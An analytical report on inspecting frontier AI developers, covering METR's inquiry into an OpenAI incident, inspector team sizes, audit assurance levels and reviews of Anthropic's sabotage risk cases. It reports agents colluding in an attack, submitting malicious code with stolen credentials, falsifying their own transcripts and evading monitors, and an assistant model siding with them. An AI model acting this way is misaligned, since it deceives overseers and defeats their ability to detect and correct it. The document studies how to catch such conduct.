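Even if the records had been complete, the team could not have read them all. METR describes most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model processes and averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures, so estimating the total requires an assumption.

If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts would total 2.6 billion tokens, or about 2 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read them all, which is 65 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. The three researchers could have read about 2.2 million words between them, or roughly one and a half transcripts, if they had read for eight hours on each of their six days.

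Hiring more people would not help much. A hundred readers would still need about eight months at 250 words a minute, which is a comfortable speed for a novel but too fast for computer commands mixed with an agent's abbreviated notes.

AI tools remove this limit. The researchers eventually made twelve passes over the full set of 2.6 billion tokens, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. OpenAI at first let them process up to 40 million tokens a minute, a speed at which twelve passes would take 13 hours. It later raised the maximum to 180 million and then to 400 million, which would cut the total to less than an hour and a half. In practice the passes take longer, because the tools also have to write up what they find. The speed that a company allows therefore limits how many questions an inspector can ask on a two-day visit.

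Some questions don't require a language model. A text search can identify the agents that used the message board, and a small random sample can show whether something is common. Rare events are harder to find. One of the twelve passes searched for agents that had considered warning a human about what the other agents were doing. It returned ten cases, of which three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anyone. A person searching by hand for a week would probably have found none of these cases.

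But the tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight what mattered most. The researchers didn't have time to make much use of the final results from three of their twelve passes. One of the three had looked for sophisticated ways of evading security checks, a subject an overseer would surely have wanted to know about. For that subject, the researchers instead used examples from an earlier search of the 285 transcripts.

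### When the assistant belongs to the inspected company

The team's main assistant was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. Copies of it worked as agents, often managing further copies, and picked out passages for the researchers to read. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible without the tools.

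Any current model might make mistakes like these. Using OpenAI's model, Sol, to read the evidence also created a conflict of interest, because Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

The researchers saw some signs of bias in Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked another copy of Sol to review the case. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. METR noticed no outright lies, but is not confident that it would have caught them.

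Forlini notes that OpenAI trains its agents to cooperate with one another. An assistant trained this way may side with the agents it is supposed to be investigating.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. When asked, the company supplied the credits, set the speed limit and switched off safety filters that had at first got in the way because they restrict work on hacking. A less cooperative company could cripple an inspection without refusing anything, by leaving the filters on and the limit low. And since the assistant runs on the company's own servers, the company could record an inspector's requests and learn where the inquiry was heading. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but the European rules on evaluating models let the Commission order such logging switched off.

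An inspector could use a different assistant. A rival developer's model would have no stake in clearing the suspects, but sending it the transcripts would reveal one company's secrets to another. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, could run on a separate machine inside the building. It might be less capable than the developer's best model, and someone would have to provide the hardware and, for a job on this scale, pay the bill that OpenAI covered with its credits.

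An inspector can measure how much any model misses by giving it cases with known answers. The OpenAI inquiry did this partly by accident. OpenAI's more careful search traced six messages where METR's tools had traced three, so the tools had missed at least half of the traceable messages. The researchers also found several cases of tampering that their search for falsified records had missed, so they treat its total of 96 transcripts as a minimum. Such misses are tolerable when inspectors report a minimum, but much more dangerous when they report that there were no cases.

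The researchers tried to check important passages by hand, but this was slow because a few lines from the middle of a transcript made little sense without the surrounding pages. An inspector can base a firm finding on an example that a person has read in context, but a claim about all 1,300 transcripts is only as reliable as the assistant's reading of them.

### How people received the inquiry

METR said the inquiry "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own staff were still working out what had happened, gave them over a thousand transcripts with the raw reasoning intact, and supplied more data when they showed they needed it. Charnock and colleagues also regard the published report as a useful model because it explains its methods and evidence, the limits on access, and the significance of the redactions.

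Online critics of the report thought the terms were far too restrictive, objecting to the size of the team, the short period it could examine and the ban on asking why the behaviour had arisen. Several were alarmed that the investigators had relied on a model involved in the attack. Some refused to call the inquiry independent, since OpenAI could cut text from the report and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Others replied that OpenAI had brought the researchers back twice.

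The two reports published on 26 August seem to support the critics' complaint about scope. Forlini describes METR's 91-page report as an account of how the agents communicated and carried out the attack. OpenAI's 37-page report covers what happened before and afterwards, including the failure of its monitoring to alert the staff running the test. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. A regulator who wants to know why OpenAI took so long to notice therefore has only OpenAI's explanation.

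In that explanation, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, which is not especially flattering. But it also chose what to leave out, and Forlini points out that the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents is missing.

The critics have a weaker case about the number of days. Once the researchers had suitable data, six days were enough to produce a detailed account of the attack, and most of the delay came from getting that data. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, but offered to go ahead without them if the report could state what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full request would take substantial extra time. Eleven days later, after its own check had confirmed the size of the gap, it agreed to provide most of the data requested in a revised proposal.

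The researchers had no right to any of this. If OpenAI had kept to its first answer, they would have published an account based on about 30% of the relevant activity. They would have included an honest warning, but they would not have known that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts. The heads of both companies have since promised to give outside assessors access like an employee's, but an expert working for an overseer would also need the power to demand the missing records.

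## Is one inspector enough?

METR's employee at Anthropic worked alone and still found weaknesses that the company had missed. Nobody knows what a second person would have added. Regulators in older industries have sent out inspectors thousands of times, both alone and in teams, and economists have used the records to estimate the difference.

### One, two or three inspectors on an oil platform

The best evidence comes from the Gulf of Mexico, where US law requires an inspection of every offshore oil and gas platform at least once a year. In 2011 about 55 inspectors covered more than 3,000 platforms. They fly out by helicopter with a checklist. If they find a violation, they can issue a warning, order the operator to stop using a piece of equipment, or shut down the whole platform until the operator fixes the problem. A shutdown can cost the operator of a large platform over $900,000 a day.

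A simple comparison of lone inspectors with teams would be misleading, because the regulator may send more people to platforms it already distrusts. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, avoided this problem by using changes in team size caused by the weather. When high winds kept inspectors from flying to part of a district, they joined colleagues going to platforms that were still reachable. Those platforms therefore got an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to their safety.

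The data covered 2,008 inspections in one district between 2003 and 2010. An extra inspector led to about 0.25 more shutdowns per inspection, compared with an average of 0.034. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.48). A comparison that leaves out the weather gives a much smaller increase of 0.034, which would still double the average.

Adding a second inspector seems to have mattered less than adding a third. Pairs did not issue significantly more sanctions of any kind than lone inspectors, but teams of three issued 0.66 more equipment orders and 0.12 more shutdowns per inspection. These figures don't use the weather, so they may partly reflect bigger teams being sent to worse platforms.

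Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest two reasons why extra inspectors might help. First, they can check more things, with one typically reviewing the paperwork while the others test safety devices with the operator. Second, they are harder to sway. Platform staff reportedly made remarks such as "there goes my bonus" to discourage inspectors from recording violations, and such remarks are easier to ignore with a colleague present. The data can't show which reason matters more.

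It is also unclear whether the extra sanctions prevented accidents. Spills, injuries and other incidents appeared to fall after visits by larger teams, but such events are so rare that the change could have been due to chance.

Muehlenbachs and colleagues recommend fewer inspections with larger teams if the regulator wants tougher enforcement. Sending an inspector alone to another platform would produce 0.021 shutdowns on average, about a twelfth of what the same inspector would add by joining a colleague. The choice is easier for an AI overseer because there are only a handful of leading developers to visit. Sending three specialists to each of the six companies that signed the White House document would take 18 people.

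### How much depends on who goes

An overseer that sends one inspector relies on that person's standards. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug factories, carried out by 783 investigators for the US Food and Drug Administration between 1990 and 2003. After allowing for differences between the factories and their products, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. The same factory could therefore face a 60% higher risk of a sanction from a strict investigator than from a lenient one.

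The FDA's guidelines for drug makers are broad, and its investigators have wide latitude in applying them. Standards for AI developers are newer and even less settled, so AI inspectors' judgments will probably vary at least as much as those of FDA investigators.

Some of the variation among drug investigators came from their training and how often they had recently done inspections. Investigators with more training found more violations, according to early results reported in Pharma Manufacturing, a trade magazine.

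Training also mattered in factories that supply multinational brands with clothes, toys and electronics. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared each factory with itself over time, so that a badly run factory would not make its auditors look strict. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Each additional training course taken by the audit team's most trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so seven courses corresponded to about one more. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors with more years at the company recorded more violations, though the increase tapered off.

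The gender mix of the team mattered too. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that female workers, who were the majority in many factories, talked more openly to women, while male managers could be more open with men. An inspector who relies on interviews at an AI developer may have a similar problem, since engineers might speak more freely to a fellow engineer than to a lawyer.

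Larger teams also recorded more violations, but the company sent them to larger factories, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a second auditor.

### The arithmetic of a second inspector

Suppose a competent inspector would find a flaw in a developer's monitoring system with probability 0.6, and so miss it with probability 0.4. If a second, equally good inspector examines the same system independently, both miss the flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it with probability 0.84. A third inspector raises that to 0.936, a gain of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 24 from adding the second.

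The calculation assumes that all the inspectors examine the same thing. If one inspector reads the paperwork while the other tests the equipment, as in the Gulf, they examine more between them but don't catch each other's mistakes.

It also assumes that the two inspectors miss flaws independently. Two people with the same training and tools will tend to overlook the same things. Suppose the same quarter of all flaws is invisible to both. An inspector who finds 60% of all flaws then finds 80% of the visible ones. Two such inspectors find 96% of the visible flaws, or 72% of the total. The second inspector now adds 12 points instead of 24, and even a hundred similar inspectors couldn't find more than 75%.

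| Share of flaws that no inspector on the team can see | Found by one | Found by two | Found by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% | 87% |
| 25% | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The three researchers at OpenAI shared a blind spot because they all relied on the same AI assistant, which at first failed to detect the falsified records. A fourth researcher using it would probably have missed them too.

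Inspectors with different strengths can find more than 84% of the flaws. Suppose half the flaws concern security and half concern biology. A security specialist finds 90% of the first half and 30% of the second, and a biologist does the reverse. Alone, each would find 60% of all the flaws, but together they would find 93%.

Two inspectors who work separately can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one lists 12 flaws and the other 10, with 8 on both lists. The first inspector found 8 of the second's 10, or 80%. If the first inspector also found 80% of all flaws, the total is about 15. The two lists contain 14 different flaws, so about one remains undiscovered. If only 3 flaws were on both lists, the same method would give a total of 40, with 21 undiscovered. One inspector's list isn't enough to make this estimate, which is too low when both inspectors tend to miss the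 same flaws.

More inspectors also produce more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two inspectors will. The inspectors can settle many of these cases by repeating the test, but a disagreement over whether a safeguard is adequate may have to go to the overseer.

### Which AI questions can one person cover?

An AI inspection may need specialists in at least five fields. Training specialists understand how a developer's tasks and rewards shape a model. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations to work out what it is doing internally. Security engineers look for ways around controls, and biologists judge whether a model's advice could help someone make a weapon. Governance specialists examine who makes the company's decisions and whether staff follow the rules.

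Few people are expert in more than one or two of these fields. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's employee at Anthropic found that changing one software setting caused the company's system to mislabel its agents' traffic, which made the traffic much less likely to be monitored. A security engineer might think to try that, but a biologist given the same three weeks probably wouldn't.

| Question | Main skills | Could one person answer it? |
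|---|---|---|
| Can an agent evade the monitor? | Security | Yes, for one system |
| Can agents reach data or computers that their tasks don't require? | Security | Yes, with access to permission records and a way to test them |
| Do training tasks reward cheating? | Training | Yes, for a random sample of tasks |
| Do managers act on alarms? | Governance, security | Possibly, with help reading the logs |
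| Did a worrying tendency appear during training and then vanish from view? | Training, interpretability | Rarely |
| Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Biology, model testing | Rarely |
| Will current safety methods work on next year's models? | Training, interpretability, security | No |

Some jobs, such as answering the question about tendencies during training, need two people. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that, during one stage of its training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. One specialist could measure such a change by testing a series of checkpoints, but explaining it would mean studying the training tasks used between those checkpoints, and perhaps the model's activations.

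For the question about next year's models, one inspector could ask the developer's researchers whether they expect their methods to keep working for another three, six or twelve months. Checking the answers would require experiments, which Charnock and colleagues expect to need substantial resources and expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's.

### The case for sending one person

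A single inspector is cheaper and easier to host. The developer may have to vet each visitor, supply a company laptop and supervise access to sensitive areas. Charnock and colleagues accept that smaller teams reduce this burden but make the review less thorough. Cost is a weak reason to send only one person to a company whose models could cause serious harm, but the shortage of qualified people is a better one.

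Sending fewer people also lowers the chance of a leak. If each visitor has a 1% chance of leaking something important, three visitors have a combined chance of about 3%. But the damage from a leak depends on how much the person who leaks knows. Three specialists who each see one part of the system may pose less danger than one generalist who sees all of it.

A single inspector is also clearly responsible for the report. In a team, each member may assume that someone else has checked a difficult point (free-riding), or members may talk one another out of an unwelcome conclusion (groupthink). A team can limit both problems by recording who examined what and letting members publish dissents.

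Finally, an overseer can appoint one expert faster than several, because it only has to check one person's conflicts of interest. This matters most after an incident, when logs may soon disappear. The overseer could send one person immediately to secure the evidence and add others later.

### Growing sympathy for the host

Inspectors who keep returning to the same place tend to report less. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector at a Florida restaurant reported 13–18% more violations than an inspector making a second visit. In Short and colleagues' data, audits recorded 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

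Inspectors new to a Florida restaurant find more violations than returning inspectors do. Jin and Lee think inspectors pay closer attention on a first visit, which would make the problem partly habit and not only friendship. Ball, who studied 4,767 FDA plant inspections, points out in Today's Medical Developments that fewer violations might mean a place has improved, but improvement can't easily explain the Florida finding.

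There is also some evidence of leniency. *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), an earlier version of the oil platform study, reported that inspectors imposed milder sanctions on companies they knew better. The summary of the later version does not mention this result, so the result deserves less weight than the finding about team size. The Gulf regulator was already taking the precaution of not assigning an inspector to the same platform two years in a row.

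The risk to independence is greatest for inspectors who stay on site, such as the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, also keeps permanent examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues favour a similar presence at AI developers because resident inspectors would learn the company's systems, notice changes as they happen and check that repairs work. They acknowledge that this closeness could also erode the inspectors' independence.

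Nuclear and banking regulators use rotation and employment restrictions to protect inspectors' independence. Rotation keeps an inspector from growing too comfortable with one company. Certain senior US bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it, which weakens the temptation to go easy on a future employer. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite a Gulf inspector who was negotiating a job with a company while inspecting its platforms.

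These rules would be harder to apply to AI inspectors because their most obvious future employers are the companies they inspect. A one-year ban could drive good candidates away, and Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer. Paying inspectors during the ban would help, but someone would have to fund it.

An expert who visits once for a week has little time to grow fond of the staff. But if an overseer keeps choosing the same expert for the same developer, the expert will gradually grow as fond of them as a resident inspector would.

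### Rotation, second readers and help from outside

In the factory audits, auditors recorded more violations as they gained experience, but fewer at factories they had audited before. This suggests that an overseer should keep experienced inspectors and move them between developers. Short and colleagues also recommend rotation, although several managers of auditing firms told them that sending the same auditor back saved time and money.

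Rotation will take up more inspection time at an AI developer than at a restaurant. If newcomers need a week to learn the company's systems, they lose a third of a three-week visit. With two inspectors, the overseer could replace one at a time, so that someone always knows the systems. This may not remove the familiarity effect entirely, because the 4% drop in Short and colleagues' data applied even if only one member of the team had been there before.

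Adding a second reader is cheaper than adding another inspector. Before the report goes to the overseer, another specialist reads it alongside the evidence and looks for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The reader can do this at the developer's office so that sensitive material stays there. Knowing the reader's view might encourage an inspector who had softened a finding under pressure to restore it. The review would catch faulty reasoning, but it would not reveal a system that the inspector never examined.

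Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer could review an inspector's findings. They have less reason to like the developer's staff, but they may share the inspector's training, tools and wish to be invited back. A reviewer from another organisation would be less likely to have the same blind spots.

The inspector could also consult a team of specialists off site. They would answer questions about biology or interpretability without seeing the developer's secrets, working from a general description or from extracts the developer had approved. This widens the range of skills while keeping most of the sensitive material with one person. But it works only if the inspector recognises when to ask. A security engineer might read a model's answer about growing a virus and see nothing unusual, so an overseer that wants to know about biological weapons should send a biologist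 as well.

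## How does an inspection compare with a full audit?

A second specialist makes an inspection more thorough, but the visit still covers a few questions over a few days. Some of an overseer's questions concern a longer period, such as whether a developer followed its published rules for protecting its models' weights over the past year. Suppose those rules limit access to staff who need the weights, and require the company to review regularly who has access and respond promptly to any sign of copying.

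The overseer could send one expert to inspect the company, require a full audit, or have an expert read the company's own written case that it kept the rules.

### How a full audit works

An auditor first needs criteria, because a phrase like "staff who need the weights" is too vague to test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests turning each promise into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that someone can check. For the weights, the controls might require a manager to approve each access request in writing, the security team to review the access list every quarter, and an engineer to investigate any alarm about a large outgoing transfer within 24 hours.

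If the company has never defined "regularly" or "promptly", almost any conduct will pass. Homewood and colleagues warn that checks on vague promises can become box-ticking. They want developers to replace optional wording with commitments that apply under stated conditions, since an auditor can't find a company in breach for not doing something it said it "may" do.

The auditor also has to decide which models to cover. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer keeps many versions of its models, including checkpoints, internal research models and custom weights stored in a customer's data centre. An audit that covered only the flagship model could pass a company that leaves its old checkpoints poorly guarded.

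Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to be in charge. Procedural evidence includes written processes and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviews and from walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a task, such as one access request, from start to finish. Technical evidence includes system logs and the auditor's own tests. Operational and technical evidence supports firmer findings, but it exposes more secrets and takes up more of the company's time.

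An auditor tests each control twice. In the design test, the auditor checks whether the control would work if everyone carried it out. An approval rule fails this test if engineers can approve their own requests. In the operating test, the auditor checks whether people did carry out the control during the period under audit. Security auditors already separate the two tests in their SOC 2 reports, which technology companies obtain to reassure customers. A Type 1 report covers design on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation over several months.

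Auditors usually test whether a control operated properly by checking a sample of cases. Suppose the company granted access to the weights 2,000 times in the year and the auditor checks 60 of those grants at random. If 5% of all the grants lacked approval, the sample has an over 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten lacked approval, the auditor would miss all ten about 74% of the time, and a thief needs only one such grant to steal the weights. A program could compare all 2,000 grants with the approvals if both are recorded electronically, so sampling matters most for checks that need judgement, such as whether the stated reason for access was good enough.

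The audit ends in an opinion, which in a limited assurance audit says that the auditor found nothing to suggest a breach. Reasonable assurance takes more work and lets the auditor state that the company complied in all important respects, or list the exceptions. Here the auditor might conclude that the company kept its rules except that it skipped the third-quarter review of the access list. If a company withholds records without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, much as Japanese and Korean courts may when a company refuses an inspection.

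The auditor then recommends repairs, and the next audit checks whether the company made them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a developer could also delay certain releases until it complies in key areas.

Even a clean opinion from a compliance audit would not establish that nobody stole the weights, or that the rules are strong enough to stop a capable thief. Homewood and colleagues treat the strength of the rules as a question of adequacy, separate from compliance.

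### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditors take on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

An AAL-1 audit, which provides limited assurance, takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors examine one AI system. They test several versions of its model through an API, see the model's raw reasoning, can switch off its safety filters, and read a limited set of internal documents. They accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might catch a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the paperwork, but not a mismatch between the paperwork and what staff do. On the question about weights, they could say little more than that the company has suitable written rules.

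An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and costs around $1 million or more. Auditors get gray-box access, samples of training logs, records of past incidents and of how the company used its computers, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they are auditing is the one customers use. They can detect negligence and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine, but they still assume those areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

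AAL-3 (high assurance) is an engagement of several years in which auditors have white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring runs throughout, so they learn of changes as they happen. The auditors should catch most concealment, but a very skeptical overseer would still not rely on them where the stakes were very high. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

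At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams work continuously, using tamper-evident logs and hardware checks. The aim is to provide enough confidence for a treaty, for instance between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-4 no earlier than late 2027, and estimated that AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

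A single-expert inspection doesn't fit on this scale, because each higher level both gives auditors deeper access and covers more of the company, while an inspection can go deep without covering much. An inspector could have AAL-3 access to one access-control system for only as long as an AAL-1 audit takes. The inspector's finding about that system might deserve more confidence than an AAL-2 auditor's, but the inspector would know less about the rest of the company than an AAL-1 auditor. At AAL-4, inspections become part of the audit, since Brundage and colleagues include unannounced visits among its methods.

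An inspection is also much cheaper. An expert who charged $3,000 a day and spent 20 days on preparation, the visit and the report would cost $60,000, a fifth of the lowest AAL-1 estimate. But computing can cost far more than the expert, as with METR's $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face inquiry.

### The audit that Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

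The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an outside auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

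The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks, which requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Illinois audit would therefore cover much of the question about weights, but the first auditors may have little history to examine. The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so the first audit of a full year under the law can't happen until 2029.

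The developer chooses the auditor, which must have employed or contracted with experts in the safety of these models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

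Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If these officials ask to see the report, the developer may still make the redactions the law permits, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. A developer could well redact details of how it guards its weights, so the officials might learn that the auditor found a deviation without learning what it was.

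The Illinois law does not specify how thorough the audit must be. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues observe that there are no agreed criteria yet that are detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. A three-week audit and a six-month one might both qualify. The fine for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, is at most $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million.

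A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. Schwab makes this objection to New York's law, which has a similar rule, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks a Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Annual audits could strengthen the incentive, because a demanding promise is riskier for a company that expects someone to check it. Schwab's remedy is to have assessors also judge the framework itself, repeat the developer's tests of its models, and attack its safeguards. Schwab concedes that judging frameworks is the hardest of these tasks, since no authoritative standard exists.

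### Reading the company's own case

METR has tried a third form of scrutiny at Anthropic. Anthropic writes an argument that a certain risk is low, and METR critiques that argument with access to some of the evidence behind it. METR does not build its own case.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or copying themselves out of the company. METR received a full draft on 20 August 2025 and published its review about ten weeks later, on 28 October. It also saw an internal critique of the draft and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on.

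One assumption was that training had not penalised the models for suspicious thoughts in their written reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide those thoughts. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The staff who gave the first answer seem to have made an honest mistake, and persistent questioning was enough to correct it.

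METR had less success checking answers independently. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

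The process improved the company's document. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, including three significant ones. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

In its 2026 reviews, METR was more critical of the reasoning but still agreed with the conclusions. It found several claims weak in the sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but accepted that the risk was very low. METR said it was more confident of this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic also argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its *Updated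 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence.

When METR released the first review, it said that it had to assume good faith behind many of Anthropic's claims, and that METR's own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### One question, three answers

An inspector with a week to examine how a company protects its model weights could compare the current access list with the approvals, try to copy a harmless test file to see whether an alarm goes off, and check how staff handled alarms on a few past dates. Finding one engineer who had access without approval is enough to show the overseer that the company broke its rules. If everything is in order, the inspector can vouch only for the controls and dates examined, not for a full year of compliance.

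An auditor can support an opinion on the whole year by testing samples from every month and checking that all four quarterly reviews took place. At AAL-2, that opinion would be good evidence that the developer wasn't careless. It would be weaker evidence that managers hadn't kept a second, unrecorded copy of the weights, since such a copy wouldn't appear in the records the auditor sampled.

An expert who reads the company's own case might notice that it describes three quarterly reviews instead of four, or that it never mentions contractors. Further questions might expose a mistake, as they did at Anthropic. But if every answer comes from the company, the expert can conclude only that, if the company's account is true, it kept its rules. METR's 2026 reviewers could also consider how the model had behaved in public. No such evidence exists for the security of model weights, because outsiders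 can't observe how a company guards them and a theft may leave no public trace.

An expert reader could ask whether the rules would stop a determined thief, which neither a compliance audit nor a narrow inspection would normally cover. METR's reviewers similarly asked whether Anthropic's argument justified its conclusion.

| | Inspection by one expert | Full audit | Reading the company's case |
|---|---|---|---|
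| Scope | One or a few narrow questions | Practices across the company, against set criteria | The claims the company makes |
| Duration | Days to about three weeks | Weeks at AAL-1, months at AAL-2, years at AAL-3 | About ten weeks for METR's first review |
| Cost | Perhaps $60,000, plus computing | From $300,000 to several million dollars a year | A small team's time |
| Depth | Potentially great, on one system | Greater at each level | Limited to what the company shares |
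| Speed | Findings within weeks | Usually one report a year | Starts only when the company has written its case |
| Assurance | Strong on the question asked, weak on the rest | Broad, but weak against deception below AAL-3 | Depends on the company's honesty |
| Exposure of secrets | One person sees a small area closely | A team sees material from many areas | A small team sees mostly selected documents |
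| Did the company protect its weights all year? | Can prove a breach, but not a year's compliance | Can support an opinion on the year | Can find gaps in the company's account |

### When an inspection is the better tool

An overseer should prefer an inspection when the dispute is about a single fact. Suppose a former employee reports that contractors could download the weights last spring, and the company denies it. An auditor who samples 60 access grants out of 2,000 would probably not pick a contractor's. An inspector could go straight to the contractors' accounts and settle the matter in days, if the logs still exist.

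Speed matters even more after an incident. An audit begins with negotiations over scope, criteria and fees, while an inspector can start at once and establish what happened. A later audit can then examine why the controls failed.

Inspections are also a good way to check an audit. Companies prepare for auditors. Homewood and colleagues recommend an internal review beforehand, so that the company can find and fix problems, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. This preparation is sensible and should make the weights safer, but it also means that auditors see a company that is ready for them. An overseer could send an inspector unannounced at another time of year to repeat a few of the auditor's tests. If the results differ, either the company has relaxed its security or the auditor missed something.

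Random visits can catch a lapsed control without a full audit. Suppose a control lapses for ten weeks of the year, and an inspector can see only whether it is working on the day of the visit. One visit in a randomly chosen week has a 19% chance of catching the lapse, and four visits in different random weeks have a 59% chance. At $60,000 each, four visits would cost $240,000, which is less than the lowest estimate for AAL-1. However, they would cover only one control, while an audit covers dozens.

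### When it gives false comfort

An inspection can mislead people when someone treats its narrow finding as a broad one. A company might announce that an independent expert examined its protection of model weights and found no problems, when the expert had spent a week looking at one model in one data centre. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part leads people to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

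They describe four ways it can happen, and each could mislead an overseer who asks about weights:

- The expert examines the best-known model, while a more dangerous one sits elsewhere with weaker protection.
- The settings change after the visit, so a true finding no longer applies.
- Two controls each work alone but fail together, for example when a backup system copies the weights to a place that the access rules don't cover.
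- The expert tests the service that customers use and finds it secure, while the internal storage behind it is exposed.

A finding about the security of model weights should last longer than one about a model's behaviour. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about models goes out of date quickly as people invent new ways round the safeguards, whereas access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly. A finding about weights can still go out of date quickly, because an administrator can undo an access rule in minutes.

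A developer that dislikes the cost of an AAL-2 audit might also try to reassure people by offering a friendly week-long inspection every year instead, on a question where it expects a favorable finding. An overseer can guard against this by choosing the question and having the expert state in the first lines of the report which copies of the weights the visit covered, on which dates, and what changes would make the finding outdated. Brundage and colleagues want the same conditions attached to audit findings, which should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

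## How much access to weights and internals does an inspector need?

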